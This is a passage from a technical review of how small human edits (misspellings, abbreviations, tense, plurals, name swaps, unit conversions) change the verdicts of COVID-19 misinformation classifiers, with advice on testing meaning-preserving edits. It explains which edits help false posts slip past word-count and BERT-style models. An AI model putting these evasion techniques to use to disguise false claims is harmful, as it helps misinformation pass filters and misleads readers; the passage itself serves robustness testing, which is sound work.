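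Another group of researchers, whose automated attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" in the propaganda example, sorted 80 of that attack's edits by hand. Their categories mostly describe how much the text changed. They judged that 66 of the 80 edits (82.5%) kept enough of the meaning for the original label to still apply. The sample favors the attack, because they chose the 20 best edits from each of four tasks by a score that increases with similarity to the original.

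| Edit kind in the game | Magomere and colleagues | Hand-sorted machine edits |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Typos | Typographic |
| Abbreviations | Typos | Synonymous |
| Tense, singular/plural | No type of their own | Grammatical |
| Names | Entity replacement | Synonymous, or a change of meaning |
| Units | No type of their own | Synonymous if the amounts are equal |
| Phrases | Parts of dialect changes and rewrites by a language model | Any category |
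| None | Casing (capital letters) | None |
| None | Negation | Usually a large change of meaning |

The two schemes correspond only loosely. Magomere and colleagues include abbreviations and slang under "typos", so that heading covers the game's second and fourth most common kinds. Rewrites by a language model are a type defined by who makes the edit, so one rewrite may contain all seven of the game's kinds. Dialect changes can also fall under several kinds. In the Singlish version of a claim about an executive order, "Biden signed" becomes "Biden just sign". A coder using the game's scheme would mark a change of tense, although Singlish speakers would still read the sentence as being about the past.

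Anyone testing a classifier should be most careful with negation edits. Magomere and colleagues change "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". Most readers would take the second sentence to mean that COVID-19 is less deadly than flu, which is also false but a different claim. The double negation puts "It is not true that" in front, which makes the statement true, so a classifier that changes its label to "genuine" is right. Both versions can be useful in claim matching, because the same fact-check helps a reader assess them, but neither works as a meaning-preserving edit in a classifier test.

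Entity replacement has a similar problem. It covers nicknames, which don't change the claim's meaning, but also the change from "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study". Magomere and colleagues describe that change as retaining the original meaning, but a fact-checker would have to look for a different study. In the hand-sorted machine edits, changing a film's release year from 1986 to 1987 counts as a large change of meaning, and swapping universities in a short claim should probably count as one too.

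A tester can combine both approaches by giving each edit two codes, one for its kind and one for how much it changed the meaning. A table of the two codes would then show, for instance, that a session produced many name edits but a third of them changed the claim.

### What the seven kinds miss

The kinds of edit reflect the classifier the players faced. Rearranging a sentence did not change its score, so players had no reason to do it. Changing capital letters would have had no effect either if the classifier converted everything to lower case, as scikit-learn does by default. The game also removed links and user tags before scoring, and it ignored accents. Players might have found other kinds of edit against a model that responds to these features.

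The spelling kind groups accidental slips with deliberate disguises, which differ in important ways. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) finds that the altered spellings people write online follow no fixed rules and often take some context to understand. It also searched online comments for the misspellings of offensive words produced by TextBugger, an automated attack known for imitating human typing errors. Only 51.6% of them appeared on Reddit, and 7.1% in a collection of more than 34 million news-site comments. A tester who wants realistic edits should therefore record whether a misspelling occurs in real posts. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) divides intentional and unintentional changes to text on social networks into ten types, with the aim of undoing them automatically. Finer divisions like these are useful when each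 type needs its own repair.

Small edits build up as people copy texts. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed thousands of memes on Facebook, which users had copied hundreds of millions of times, and found that the further apart two versions were in the chain of copying, the greater the edit distance between them. That finding doesn't show how much of the change comes from abbreviations, names or units.

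Yan and colleagues, whose study is closer to the subject of the game, examined about 240,000 COVID-19 tweets from January to May 2020 that linked to news articles. In 63% of the tweets, the user added nothing to the link or the article's title. Another 22% consisted mostly of the user's own words, and the remaining 15% or so combined the title with a comment. The researchers distinguish comments that elaborate on the article, restate its main idea, shift the emphasis, deny it or are unrelated to it. Of these, only restating the main idea resembles what the game's players did.

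Yan and colleagues found that tweets in which users had added or changed something spread 1.28 times as much as plain copies, after adjusting for differences such as the size of the user's audience. Magomere and colleagues cite this study as evidence that edited claims spread more widely. But Yan and colleagues mostly measured commentary, which may attract attention for reasons that don't apply to edits such as replacing "coronavirus" with "covid19". They also classed articles as misinformation by the outlet that published them, without checking each claim.

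The field evidence therefore gives no estimate of how often people make each of the seven kinds of edit when they aren't shown a score. To weight the kinds by how common they are in practice, a tester would have to code a sample of real posts that repeat the same false claim. The tester would also need codes for added commentary, slang, dialect and capital letters, which have no kinds of their own in the game's scheme.

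## Edits that change the form of a word: spelling, abbreviation, tense and number

Of the 421 edits that Cegin and colleagues counted in their game, 214 changed the form of a word. The player misspells the word or corrects its spelling, abbreviates it or writes it out in full, or changes its tense or number. Readers barely notice most of these changes, but a word-count model treats each form as a separate word.

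In a linear TF-IDF model, replacing one form with another changes the score s by roughly

(w_new × f_new - w_old × f_old) / L

where w is the weight the model learned for a form, f is the form's TF-IDF factor, and L is the length of the row before scaling. The new form's term is zero for most misspellings, because they never occurred in training. An abbreviation, a past tense or a plural often has a weight of its own, which may help or hurt.

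Cegin and colleagues give no scores for their example edits, but other studies have measured the effects of misspellings and changes to verbs. Scores for hand-made abbreviations and nouns switched between singular and plural are hard to find, so a tester has to reason about those edits from how the models work.

### Spelling

In the game's published example, a player corrected "apperaing" to "appearing". The tweet was not among the training posts, so the model probably had no column for this misspelling. If so, the correction added "appearing" to the row and removed nothing. Misspelling "appearing" would remove it from the row.

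A misspelling that appears in the training data can have its own weight. By default, scikit-learn keeps words that occur in only one text. With 6,420 training posts, such a word gets a TF-IDF factor of about 9.1, the highest possible. One false post containing "vacine" may therefore be enough to make that spelling count against "real".

Misspelling a word that has no weight can backfire. Suppose a tweet has 22 different words, 21 with a factor of 4 and one rare word with a factor of 8 and no weight. The length of the row before scaling is √(21 × 4² + 8²) = 20. If a player misspells the rare word, it drops out of the row, the length falls to about 18.3, and scaling makes every other entry 9% larger. If those other words count against "real", the confidence in "real" falls.

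A transformer still receives fragments of a misspelt word, such as "nat", "ue" and "e" from "natuee", but it has to infer the rest of the word's meaning from the surrounding words. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* cites a 2022 test of two French versions of BERT. The test compared the tokens of misspelt words with those of the correct forms, for 100 words from each of three fields. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.19 for legal texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical texts.

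It is unclear whether the fragments do any harm beyond the loss of the word. The same survey cites a 2019 study in which misspellings hurt BERT significantly more than adding or removing whole words did. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, found little difference. Their BERT classifier, which sorts questions by type, scored 90.4 on the original questions, 75.1 with a word missing, and between 76.1 and 78.8 with a random letter error in one word. (The figure for missing words comes from only 200 texts.)

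A tester can settle this for a particular classifier by submitting three versions of a text: the original, one with a word misspelt, and one with that word deleted. If the last two get the same score, the misspelling works only by hiding the word.

#### Measured effects

Some of the clearest scores for single misspellings come from toxicity detection. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) cites a 2017 study of Perspective, a toxicity classifier created by Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Perspective scored a comment that called people who disagreed about climate change idiots at 0.84, but changing "idiot" to "idiiot" cut the score to 0.20. That is a drop of about 3.0 on the logarithmic scale, slightly more than the average tweet in the misinformation game needed to reach 50%. When Ye and colleagues submitted the misspelt comment in 2022, however, it scored 0.88. A published example can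 stop working when the developer updates the model, so a tester should rerun old examples before relying on them.

Ye and colleagues also built a larger test from misspellings that people had written on social media. In each toxic comment, a program replaced the word that mattered most to a BERT classifier with one of these misspellings. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the misspelt ones. Because the program chose which word to replace, a person who misspelt words at random would probably lower the detection rate by less.

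*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports results on COVID-19 misinformation, the subject of the game. DeepWordBug, an automated attack that changes letters, flipped 48% of the verdicts of an LSTM classifier, 39% of those of a BERT classifier and 28% of those of a RoBERTa classifier. RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and this classifier had also been trained on adversarial examples. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces whole words, flipped 84%, 74% and 68% respectively. These classifiers are therefore vulnerable to misspellings, but testing only misspellings will miss many of the flips that other words would produce.

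Typos affect larger models less. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of decisions by Tev1-0.8B, 8.0% by Tev1-4B and 6.0% by Nimble-9B. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports the same trend with typos in up to 16 tokens, though even the larger models lost some accuracy.

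The effect of typos also depends on the type of text. The same heavy typos changed 28% of the small model's decisions on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that test whether one sentence follows from another. They changed at most 3% on descriptions of patients, which the study attributes to redundant clinical clues that remain despite the typos. A false tweet of about 22 words is probably more like the sentence pairs, since it rarely makes its claim twice.

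More realistic typos have smaller effects. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a catalogue of 68 small edits for testing language models and gives early results on 1,172 science questions. Typos modelled on how people mistype lowered accuracy by 2.30 percentage points on average. In one case, misspelling "What best describes skin?" as "Whaft best describeSS skin?" changed a model's answer from "flexible" to "brittle".

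Small edits mostly flip answers that the model rated only slightly more probable than the next choice. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions and grouped the correct answers by margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. In every model, the quarter with the smallest margins had the highest flip rate. The tweets in the game had an average margin of 87 points at the start, so a single misspelling would rarely have flipped the verdict. For comparing edits on such texts, recording changes in the score is better than counting flips, which would make most single edits look useless.

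#### When correcting an error changes the verdict

According to the annotation notes in *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false passages in fake news, spelling errors can be a further sign that an article is not genuine, because genuine news outlets usually proofread their stories. This remark is about how people read articles, and the study doesn't measure whether a classifier also learns to treat spelling errors as a sign of fake news.

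A classifier could well learn to associate misspellings with false posts from the game's training data, where the genuine examples come from verified accounts, including official ones. A word-count model can learn only the particular errors that occur in training. A transformer might also learn that odd sequences of word fragments go with false posts, and could then react to errors it has never seen. In either case, correcting the spelling would make a false tweet look more genuine to the classifier. Cegin and colleagues do not report how many of their 48 spelling edits were corrections, so their counts cannot show whether this happened.

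To check whether a model uses errors as a sign of falsehood, a tester can correct the errors in a set of false posts and add similar errors to a set of genuine ones. If it does, the verdicts on the first set should move towards "real" and those on the second towards "false". Switching between British and American spelling is a useful comparison, because a word-count model treats "programme" and "program" as different words, though neither is an error.

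#### When a misspelling changes the claim

A misspelling preserves the claim if readers still recognise the intended word. This depends on the error. When Ye and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each altered spelling could stand in for the original, they rejected more than 30% of the comments with dropped letters or special characters. Comments with capitals that spelt out a second word, as in "repubLIEcans", lost only 11%. (That spelling adds an insult, so it would be a poor choice for a test of meaning-preserving edits.)

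The worst spelling errors produce another real word. Changing one letter turns "masks are not effective" into "masks are now effective", which reverses the claim. The reader has no reason to suspect a typo, and a classifier may be right to change its verdict. Tran includes a milder error of this type, "which off the following", where the grammar makes the intended word obvious. A misspelt name can refer to another person, and swapping the digits in "48 hours" changes the claim, so spelling tests should not alter names or numbers.

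### Abbreviations

The game's published abbreviation edit changes "72 hours after death" to "72h hours after death". The leftover "hours" affects both how the phrase reads and which words the model receives. By default, scikit-learn treats any unbroken run of two or more letters or digits as a word, so the edit only replaces "72" with "72h". If the player had written "72h after death", the edit would also have removed "hours".

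Some abbreviations have less obvious effects under the same default settings, which also convert everything to lower case:

| Full form | Short form | Effect on the word counts |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 72h | Removes "72" and "hours", adds "72h" |
| intensive care unit | ICU | Removes three words, adds "icu" |
| World Health Organization | WHO | Removes three words, adds "who", which shares a column with the pronoun |
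| United States | U.S. | Removes two words and adds nothing, because "u" and "s" are too short |

The classifier learns the weight of each form from the training texts that contain it. The weight of "icu" depends on whether genuine or false posts used that abbreviation, and the weights of "intensive", "care" and "unit" depend on every post in which those words appeared, including posts about other kinds of care. The weight of "who" mostly reflects its use as a pronoun. If the classifier leaves out very common words, as many do, it also drops "WHO". Cegin and colleagues do not say whether their classifier did this.

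A transformer, even a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, can use the surrounding words to tell the organisation from the pronoun. It probably also splits "72h" into "72" and "h", which would preserve the number. A common abbreviation should therefore usually change a transformer's score less than a word-count model's. This is an expectation based on how the models process text, and unusual abbreviations could still change a transformer's score a lot.

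Tran lists abbreviations among the edits that can change a model's answer, because the short and full forms produce different tokens and suggest different levels of formality. Formality is relevant to misinformation because a classifier may have learned the style of official accounts. But the early results do not include a score for abbreviations. Ye and colleagues use the label "Abbr", but for misspellings that drop letters, such as "stupd".

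Older evidence suggests that abbreviations may be easier for a classifier to handle than random errors. In the 2007 experiment that *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes, the word-count classifiers did better on noisy text from call-centre logs, emails and text messages than on text with artificial errors. The researchers noticed that real writers repeat their abbreviations and mistakes. A classifier can learn a short form that recurs, but a random misspelling may never appear again. However, the experiment compared different collections of text, so other differences could explain part of the result.

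An abbreviation preserves the claim if the intended readers know it and only one meaning fits. "ICU" is safe in a tweet about hospitals. "2m" is riskier because it can mean two metres, two minutes or two million, and readers need the other words in "keep 2m apart" to tell which. "CDC" usually means the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it can also mean Africa's CDC, so abbreviating either name can change which agency the claim seems to be about. Writing out an abbreviation can also change the claim if the editor chooses the wrong full form.

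Shortening a term can fail to change the verdict if the short form is more strongly associated with false posts in the training data than the full form is. False posts may have used "icu" more than genuine posts did, in which case writing the term out, rather than shortening it, would help a post pass as genuine. A tester with access to a linear model can compare the weights of the two forms directly. For other models, the tester can put both forms into several texts and average the difference in score. Several texts are needed because a transformer may treat the same abbreviation differently in another sentence.

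### Tense

The game's tense example changes "Facebook post that compares deaths in Italy" to "Facebook post is comparing deaths in Italy". This removes "that" and "compares" from the word counts and adds "is" and "comparing". A true change of tense often also replaces a verb and adds or removes a helper verb such as "is", "has" or "will".

The helper verb may matter as much as the main verb. Common words have low TF-IDF factors, but they appear often enough in training data for a model to learn reliable weights for them. They can also reflect a writer's style. For instance, official accounts may report new figures with "has been", while false posts may announce things with "will". This is a guess about the game's data, though frequent words do predict the labels in some other misinformation datasets. If a classifier leaves out common words, the edit only changes "compares" to "comparing",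 and neither form is likely to be frequent in COVID-19 posts.

Przybyła and colleagues report an automated attack on a sentence that criticises two writers for "their attempt to explain it away". Changing "explain" to "explained" changed the label given by an LSTM propaganda classifier. They do not publish the scores for this pair or the direction of the change. Of the 80 strong examples they sorted by hand, 9 were grammatical changes like this one and 13 were typographic. None of the 9 came from the hyperpartisan news articles, perhaps because one verb makes little difference in a long text.

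"Their attempt to explained it away" is ungrammatical, and a careful person would not write it on purpose. The example shows that the classifier reacts to the form of the verb, but not what would happen after a grammatical change of tense. A person changing the tense would normally adjust other words to fit, which the program did not have to do.

Moradi and Samwald provide average figures for changes to verbs. They used rules to switch verbs between present and past, or between singular and plural, which turned "What does a barometer measure?" into "What do a barometer measure?". Their results for two models and two tasks were:

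| Test texts | BERT, questions | BERT, film reviews | RoBERTa, questions | RoBERTa, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Verb tense changed | 89.0 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Singular and plural verbs switched | 88.2 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 76.5 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 76.2 |

Changing the tense lowered scores by 1.4 to 5.4 points, while swapping two letters in a word lowered them by at least 13. This is consistent with how the models process words, since "was" and "were" appeared many times in their pretraining, while a word with swapped letters gets split into unfamiliar pieces. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and the tasks did not include misinformation detection. Tense may matter more there if genuine and false posts describe events differently.

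Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many verdicts flip, because some edits turn right answers into wrong ones and others do the opposite. Tran found that replacing words with similar ones, such as "of" with "off", left average accuracy nearly unchanged in every model, although about fifty answers changed in each. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, avoids this problem by counting every text on which the model's correctness changes, in either direction. Anyone testing tense edits should do the same and report flips towards "real" and towards "false" separately.

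*FLUKE* tests spelling, sentence structure, style and much else, but has no separate test for tense or for singular and plural. Otmakhova and colleagues find that models, including recent large ones, are generally more sensitive to fluent changes of syntax or style than to corrupted letters. That is a reason to keep testing grammatical edits on new models even if misspellings no longer have much effect, although it doesn't show that models are sensitive to changes of tense.

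A tense edit preserves the claim only if it doesn't change when the event happens or whether it has happened. Changing "the government will close all schools in May" to "the government closed all schools in May" turns a plan into a past event. Fact-checkers could confirm the plan from an announcement, but to confirm the past event they would have to find out whether the schools closed. "Garlic cures covid" is a general claim, while "garlic cured covid" may describe one recovery. Changing "the drug has been banned" to "the drug was banned" removes the suggestion that the ban still applies.

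Other changes are safe. Headlines often use the present tense for past events, so "army closes airport" and "army closed airport" usually make the same claim. In reported speech, "claimed that a vaccine has been discovered" can become "claimed that a vaccine had been discovered" if the context makes clear that nothing has changed since. Changing "compares" to "is comparing" is also fine for a Facebook post, because the comparison continues for as long as the post is online.

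The tester should ask what date and what evidence a fact-checker would look for, and discard the edit if the answers differ between the two versions. The date of the post can matter too. "Schools will close on Monday" and "schools closed on Monday" may refer to the same day if the second version appears a week later, but neither a classifier nor a person can determine that from the text alone.

### Singular and plural

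The game's published example shows no edit, but the intended change was presumably between "salads" and "salad". A word-count model counts these as two different words unless the system first reduces words to their stems.

Since few COVID-19 posts mention salad, the training texts may contain only one of the forms, or neither. If neither has a column, the edit does nothing. If only "salads" has one, changing it to "salad" removes the word from the model's input, as a misspelling would. If only "salad" has one, the edit adds a word to the input. For a more common pair, such as "vaccine" and "vaccines", the effect depends on the weights of the two forms. People might write "vaccines" in genuine posts about vaccines in general and "a vaccine" in false announcements, which would make the plural look more genuine, but another dataset could have the opposite pattern.

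In a transformer, the singular and plural forms of a noun should usually be closer, because they either share a word piece or probably have similar vectors. Changing a noun's number should therefore have a smaller effect than misspelling it. The figures for singular and plural verbs in Moradi and Samwald's table are consistent with this, but those edits switch between "does" and "do", which introduces a grammatical error that a noun edit might not.

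*It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) describes Morpheus, a program that goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a text and picks the form of each that most increases the model's error. The paper gives examples in which these changes misled reading comprehension and translation models. It does not test changes in noun number separately, and because Morpheus searches for the most harmful forms, its results are weak evidence of how an average switch from singular to plural would affect a model.

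Stemming removes much of the effect of these edits in a word-count model. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces "salad" and "salads" to "salad", and "compares" and "comparing" to "compar". The tense example would then change only "that" and "is". Irregular forms such as "find" and "found" stay separate, because a stemmer only cuts off endings. Stemming can also merge words that a tester may want to keep apart, such as "vaccine" and "vaccination", which have the same Porter stem. Cegin and colleagues do not say whether their classifier used a stemmer, so it isn't clear why switching nouns between singular and plural would have worked in their game. A tester can check for stemming by submitting two texts that differ only in whether a common noun is singular or plural. If a linear model gives both texts exactly the same score in several such pairs, it probably merges the forms or lacks columns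 for them.

Changing a noun's number often forces other words to change, which prevents such a clean comparison. For example, changing "masks are useless" to "a mask is useless" also changes the verb and adds an article. (The default settings drop "a", but a transformer reads it.) The tester could then attribute a change in the verdict to the noun when "is" caused it. Nouns that don't control a verb are easier to test, as when "avoid salads" becomes "avoid salad".

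Switching a noun between singular and plural preserves a claim only if the claim still covers the same things. "Avoid salads" and "avoid salad" both advise against a type of food, so the same fact-check applies. "A vaccine causes infertility" may refer to one product, while "vaccines cause infertility" covers all of them, and evidence about a single vaccine would not settle the second claim. Changing "a doctor says masks are harmful" to "doctors say masks are harmful" strengthens the claim by suggesting that several experts agree. Finding one such doctor would confirm the first version but not the second.

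A singular noun can also make a general claim. "A mask does not stop the virus" normally refers to masks of any kind, just like "masks do not stop the virus", so a rule against changing "a" to a plural would reject some good edits. A better test is whether one counterexample would refute both versions and whether one example would prove both. If "a vaccine causes infertility" means that some vaccine does, a single vaccine that causes infertility would prove it, but would not prove the plural version.

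## Edits that restate the content: names, units and phrases

In the other 207 edits that Cegin and colleagues counted, players restated the content by using another name, converting a unit or rewording a phrase. These edits are harder to judge than misspellings because the reader has to know whether two names refer to the same thing or two amounts are equal.

### Names

The game's published example changes "a vaccine for coronavirus" to "a vaccine for covid19". Successful players reused this swap, and the change from "covid-19" to "covid19", to get a head start on new tweets.

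#### How a classifier links a name to a label

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, shows how such a link forms. It weights each word by the logarithm of the word's frequency in genuine texts divided by its frequency in false ones. Suppose "covid19" is three times as frequent in genuine posts, and "coronavirus" three times as frequent in false ones. The weights are then 1.1 and -1.1, so replacing "coronavirus" with "covid19" adds 2.2 to the score s. A tweet that starts at 6.35%, the game's average, would rise to 38%.

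Those frequencies are invented, and the game's linear model learns all its weights together, so each word's weight also depends on which words tend to occur with it. But neither method takes account of what a name refers to, so two names for one disease get opposite weights if different people use them.

That is roughly what happened in the game's training data, where "covid19" is more common in genuine posts and "coronavirus" in false ones. *Transformer based Automatic COVID-19 Fake News Detection System* (2021) lists other words that are common under only one label. "Indiafightscorona", a campaign hashtag, is common in genuine posts, while "hydroxychloroquine", "china" and "muslim" are common in false ones. A classifier trained on this data may therefore label too many genuine posts about China or Muslims as false.

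Frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In *Identification of COVID-19 related Fake News via Neural Stacking*, Koloski, Stepišnik-Perdih and colleagues (2021) found that "coronavirus" was among the words that stood out in the false posts in the same data. But when they applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words behind it, to one of their trained models, both "covid19" and "coronavirus" were among the most important words for the label "real". That model combines many small decision trees, so a word's effect can depend on which other words are present. The players' favourite edit might have little effect on such a model.

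Removing the hyphen from "covid-19" can also change the verdict. By default, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* treats punctuation as a break between words, so "covid-19" becomes "covid" and "19", while "covid19" stays whole. Patwa and colleagues removed non-alphanumeric characters before training the baseline that the game adopted. If their program deleted the hyphen without leaving a space, both spellings would become "covid19" and the edit would change nothing. The players' success with this edit suggests that the game's classifier treated the two spellings differently. A tester can check this by submitting both spellings in the same sentence.

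The dataset still seems to be in use. *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2026) describes a collection of 3,360 genuine and 3,060 false tweets, the same numbers as in the game's training set. New classifiers trained on the dataset could learn the same links.

#### Links that change with time and topic

In the second collection of COVID-19 tweets that Bang and colleagues used, "#coronavirus" was the most frequent term in the genuine tweets. The collection contains only 260 tweets, 37 of them false, so its word lists are not very reliable. Still, a tester should not assume that "covid19" raises the score for "real" in every COVID-19 classifier.

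Links between names and labels can even reverse. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted how often false items on Weibo, a Chinese social network, mentioned particular people, places and companies:

| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | False | Items, 2018 | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
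| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

A classifier trained on the earlier items could treat Trump's name as a sign of genuine news, which would have been badly wrong in 2018. Some of the early percentages come from very few items (only one of the 29 about Trump was false), but a classifier can still learn from that few.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much these links matter. Alongside the main classifier, they trained a second network that saw only the names, so that the main classifier would rely less on names. They then made predictions with the main classifier alone. For one BERT-based model, the average probability of "fake" on false items rose from 0.49 to 0.58, but the F1 score, averaged over both labels, rose only from 75.9% to 77.3%. Names therefore seem to cause a small share of the errors, though the method may have removed only part of their influence. The gains were mostly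 larger on Weibo than on English celebrity news, where the articles are about five times as long. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long articles contain other clues, such as writing style. If so, names should matter more in short texts such as tweets.

Rare names may be the most strongly linked to a verdict. In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) estimated how much each word contributed to the output of a BERT classifier trained on news from the 2016 US election. The words with the most extreme contributions included names that occurred only once or twice in the data, such as "Sanford" and "Gore". "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to zero, probably because many kinds of publication mentioned them. A tester who tries only famous names could miss the names that influence the verdict most.

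A tester who swaps two names to see whether the classifier links either one to a verdict should include genuine texts and make the swap in both directions. If changing "covid19" to "coronavirus" makes the classifier label genuine posts as false, the classifier may be blocking accurate information because of the name the writer chose.

#### Another name, a vaguer description or a different thing

A name edit preserves the claim when both names refer to the same thing in that sentence. The vaccine example passes this test because, although COVID-19 is the disease and the coronavirus is its cause, a vaccine for one is also a vaccine for the other.

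The same swap can make a different claim false. "Disinfectant labels listed coronavirus before 2020" is true, because coronaviruses are a family and several were known before the pandemic, but "Disinfectant labels listed covid19 before 2020" is false. A tester therefore needs to check the swap in each claim.

Replacing a name with a vaguer description is riskier because it can change whether the claim is true. "Hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths from covid" is false, but "an old, cheap drug reduces deaths from covid" is true, because the steroid dexamethasone does so in severely ill patients. The edit removes a word that is common in false posts, so the classifier's score for "real" might well rise, and that would be correct because the new claim is true. A description is safe only if the reader can still identify the same thing. "The US president" can replace "Donald Trump" in a 2020 post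 about something he did in office, but in a 2022 post it would mean Joe Biden.

Replacing a name with that of a different person, place or organisation makes a new claim. Flores and Hao did this deliberately. They took true statements about American politicians and replaced each name with a random one from the other party, keeping only statements that the change would make untrue. One headline about John Kerry rejecting suggestions of US involvement in a coup in Turkey became a headline about Sarah Sanders. Here a classifier should change its verdict to "fake":

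| Edit | Classifier trained on politicians' statements | Classifier trained on election news |
|---|---|---|
| Different politician: labels changed | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Different politician: average change in probability of "fake" | +5.2 points | +1.4 points |
| Sentence negated: labels changed | 15.5% | 0.3% |

Both classifiers kept most of their verdicts although the statements were no longer true. The first was also weak to begin with, with an accuracy of 57.5% on two labels. Changing a name had more effect than negating a sentence, which suggests that the classifiers relied more on individual words than on what the sentence claimed. (The program that negated the sentences used simple rules, so it may have missed some.)

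*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the term "fact distortion" for changes to the people, times, places or extent in an article. Such tests are useful, but an unchanged label may be a failure after a distortion, whereas it is the desired result after a meaning-preserving edit. A single flip rate that combines both kinds of edit is therefore meaningless.

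An edit meant to restate the content can easily change it by accident. Przybyła and colleagues describe an automated edit that changes "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in a long article about the Syrian army retaking the city. They count the edit as successful because the classifier judges the article's political bias, which stays the same. If the same edit were made in a short post, a fact-checker would have to investigate a different part of the city.

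Names also affect the predictions of language models that work from a prompt instead of labelled training texts. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences that contained enough evidence for the correct label, then inserted different names. For example, a sentence about funding claims that collapsed when partners asked for proof should be labelled "not credible" whether it names Sweden or Algeria. Across 16 models, the names of Western and wealthier countries moved predictions towards favourable labels, while the names of right-wing politicians and of defence and pharmaceutical companies moved predictions towards unfavourable labels. The bias was stronger in larger models and weaker in models trained to follow instructions.

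These scores compare each name with the average for similar names, so they don't show how many verdicts would flip. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. But the result on pharmaceutical companies suggests that naming a vaccine's maker could count against a post about COVID-19. A tester could check this without changing the claim by replacing "the Pfizer vaccine" with "Comirnaty", the brand name of the same product.

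### Units

The published example, changing "48 hours" to "2 days", is an exact conversion, but people sometimes count days by the calendar. Someone might call sweets made on Monday evening two days old on Wednesday morning, after only 36 hours. The difference hardly matters in the tweet about milk sweets, but it could matter in a rule about when a patient may leave quarantine.

#### What the model receives

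Scikit-learn's default settings, which split words at punctuation and drop single characters, have odd effects on numbers:

| Original | Rewritten | Change in the amount | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2 days | none | 48, hours | days |
| 48 hours | 3 days | +50% | 48, hours | days |
| 6 feet | 1.83 metres | under 0.1% | feet | 83, metres |
| 6 feet | 2 metres | +9% | feet | metres |
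| 1,000 grams | 1 kilogram | none | 000, grams | kilogram |

With these settings, "2 days" and "3 days" give the model the same input and so get the same score. If "2 days" flips the label, so does "3 days", although only "2 days" preserves the claim. Cegin and colleagues do not publish their settings, but a tester can check any classifier for this behaviour by submitting both versions. If the scores are identical, the flip comes from the unit word and the loss of "48", not the new number.

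Digits themselves may also affect the verdict of a classifier trained on this dataset. Patwa and colleagues labelled a tweet from an official source genuine if it contained useful information, such as numbers, dates or government policies, so posts full of figures went into the genuine class. Koloski and colleagues trained a classifier only on simple measurements, including word lengths and counts of digits, punctuation marks, hashtags and vowels, and it reached an F1 score of 78%. They do not report how much of this came from the digits, but a tester can check whether digits affect a classifier by comparing its verdicts on "48 hours" and "forty-eight hours".

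An LSTM that reads whole words learns little about rare numbers, and many systems use one shared vector for all unknown words, so the model might not be able to distinguish "1.83" from "7.41". An LSTM that uses word pieces avoids this problem because it can build unfamiliar numbers from smaller parts.

BERT's tokeniser splits "1.83" into "1", "." and "83", so a BERT classifier receives all the digits. It still has to learn that 48 hours equals 2 days. Pretraining may help, but training on true and false labels provides little training signal for this arithmetic. The leading language models of late 2026 can convert units easily, but they may still give the two versions different verdicts, so a tester has to check.

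#### Rounded conversions

Six feet is 1.83 metres, so changing it to "2 metres" increases the distance by about 9%. This is harmless in loose advice to keep apart, but it can change whether a claim that states a limit is true.

Rounding 6 feet to 2 metres can make a true claim false or a false claim true. Suppose an experiment finds that droplets travel at most 1.9 metres. The claim "some droplets travelled more than 6 feet" is then true, but it becomes false if "6 feet" is changed to "2 metres". The same edit makes the false claim "no droplets travelled more than 6 feet" true.

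A tester can quickly check a unit edit by converting the new amount back and rounding it as the original was rounded. If the original says "6 feet", the edit "2 metres" fails because it converts to 6.6 feet, which rounds to 7. "1.8 metres" passes because it converts to 5.9 feet, which rounds to 6. This check only catches careless rounding. If the claim depends on an exact limit, the tester should use the exact conversion or leave the unit alone.

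Some conversions need more than multiplying by a fixed number. A temperature of 50°F is 10°C, but a rise of 50°F is a rise of about 28°C. A month is not always 30 days. Converting dollars to euros requires the exchange rate on the date of the claim, and even then a fact-checker may not find the converted figure in the original budget or contract.

The most common failure is probably changing the number or the unit but not both. An editor can also convert one amount and overlook another that depends on it. If a post says that a virus survives for "48 hours on steel but only 24 on cardboard", changing "48 hours" to "2 days" could lead a reader to take "24" to mean 24 days.

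### Phrases

The published phrase edit turns "Cure for Corona Virus." into "Treatment for #covid19!". For a word-count model, "treatment" and "covid19" replace "cure", "corona" and "virus". The new punctuation has no effect under the default settings.

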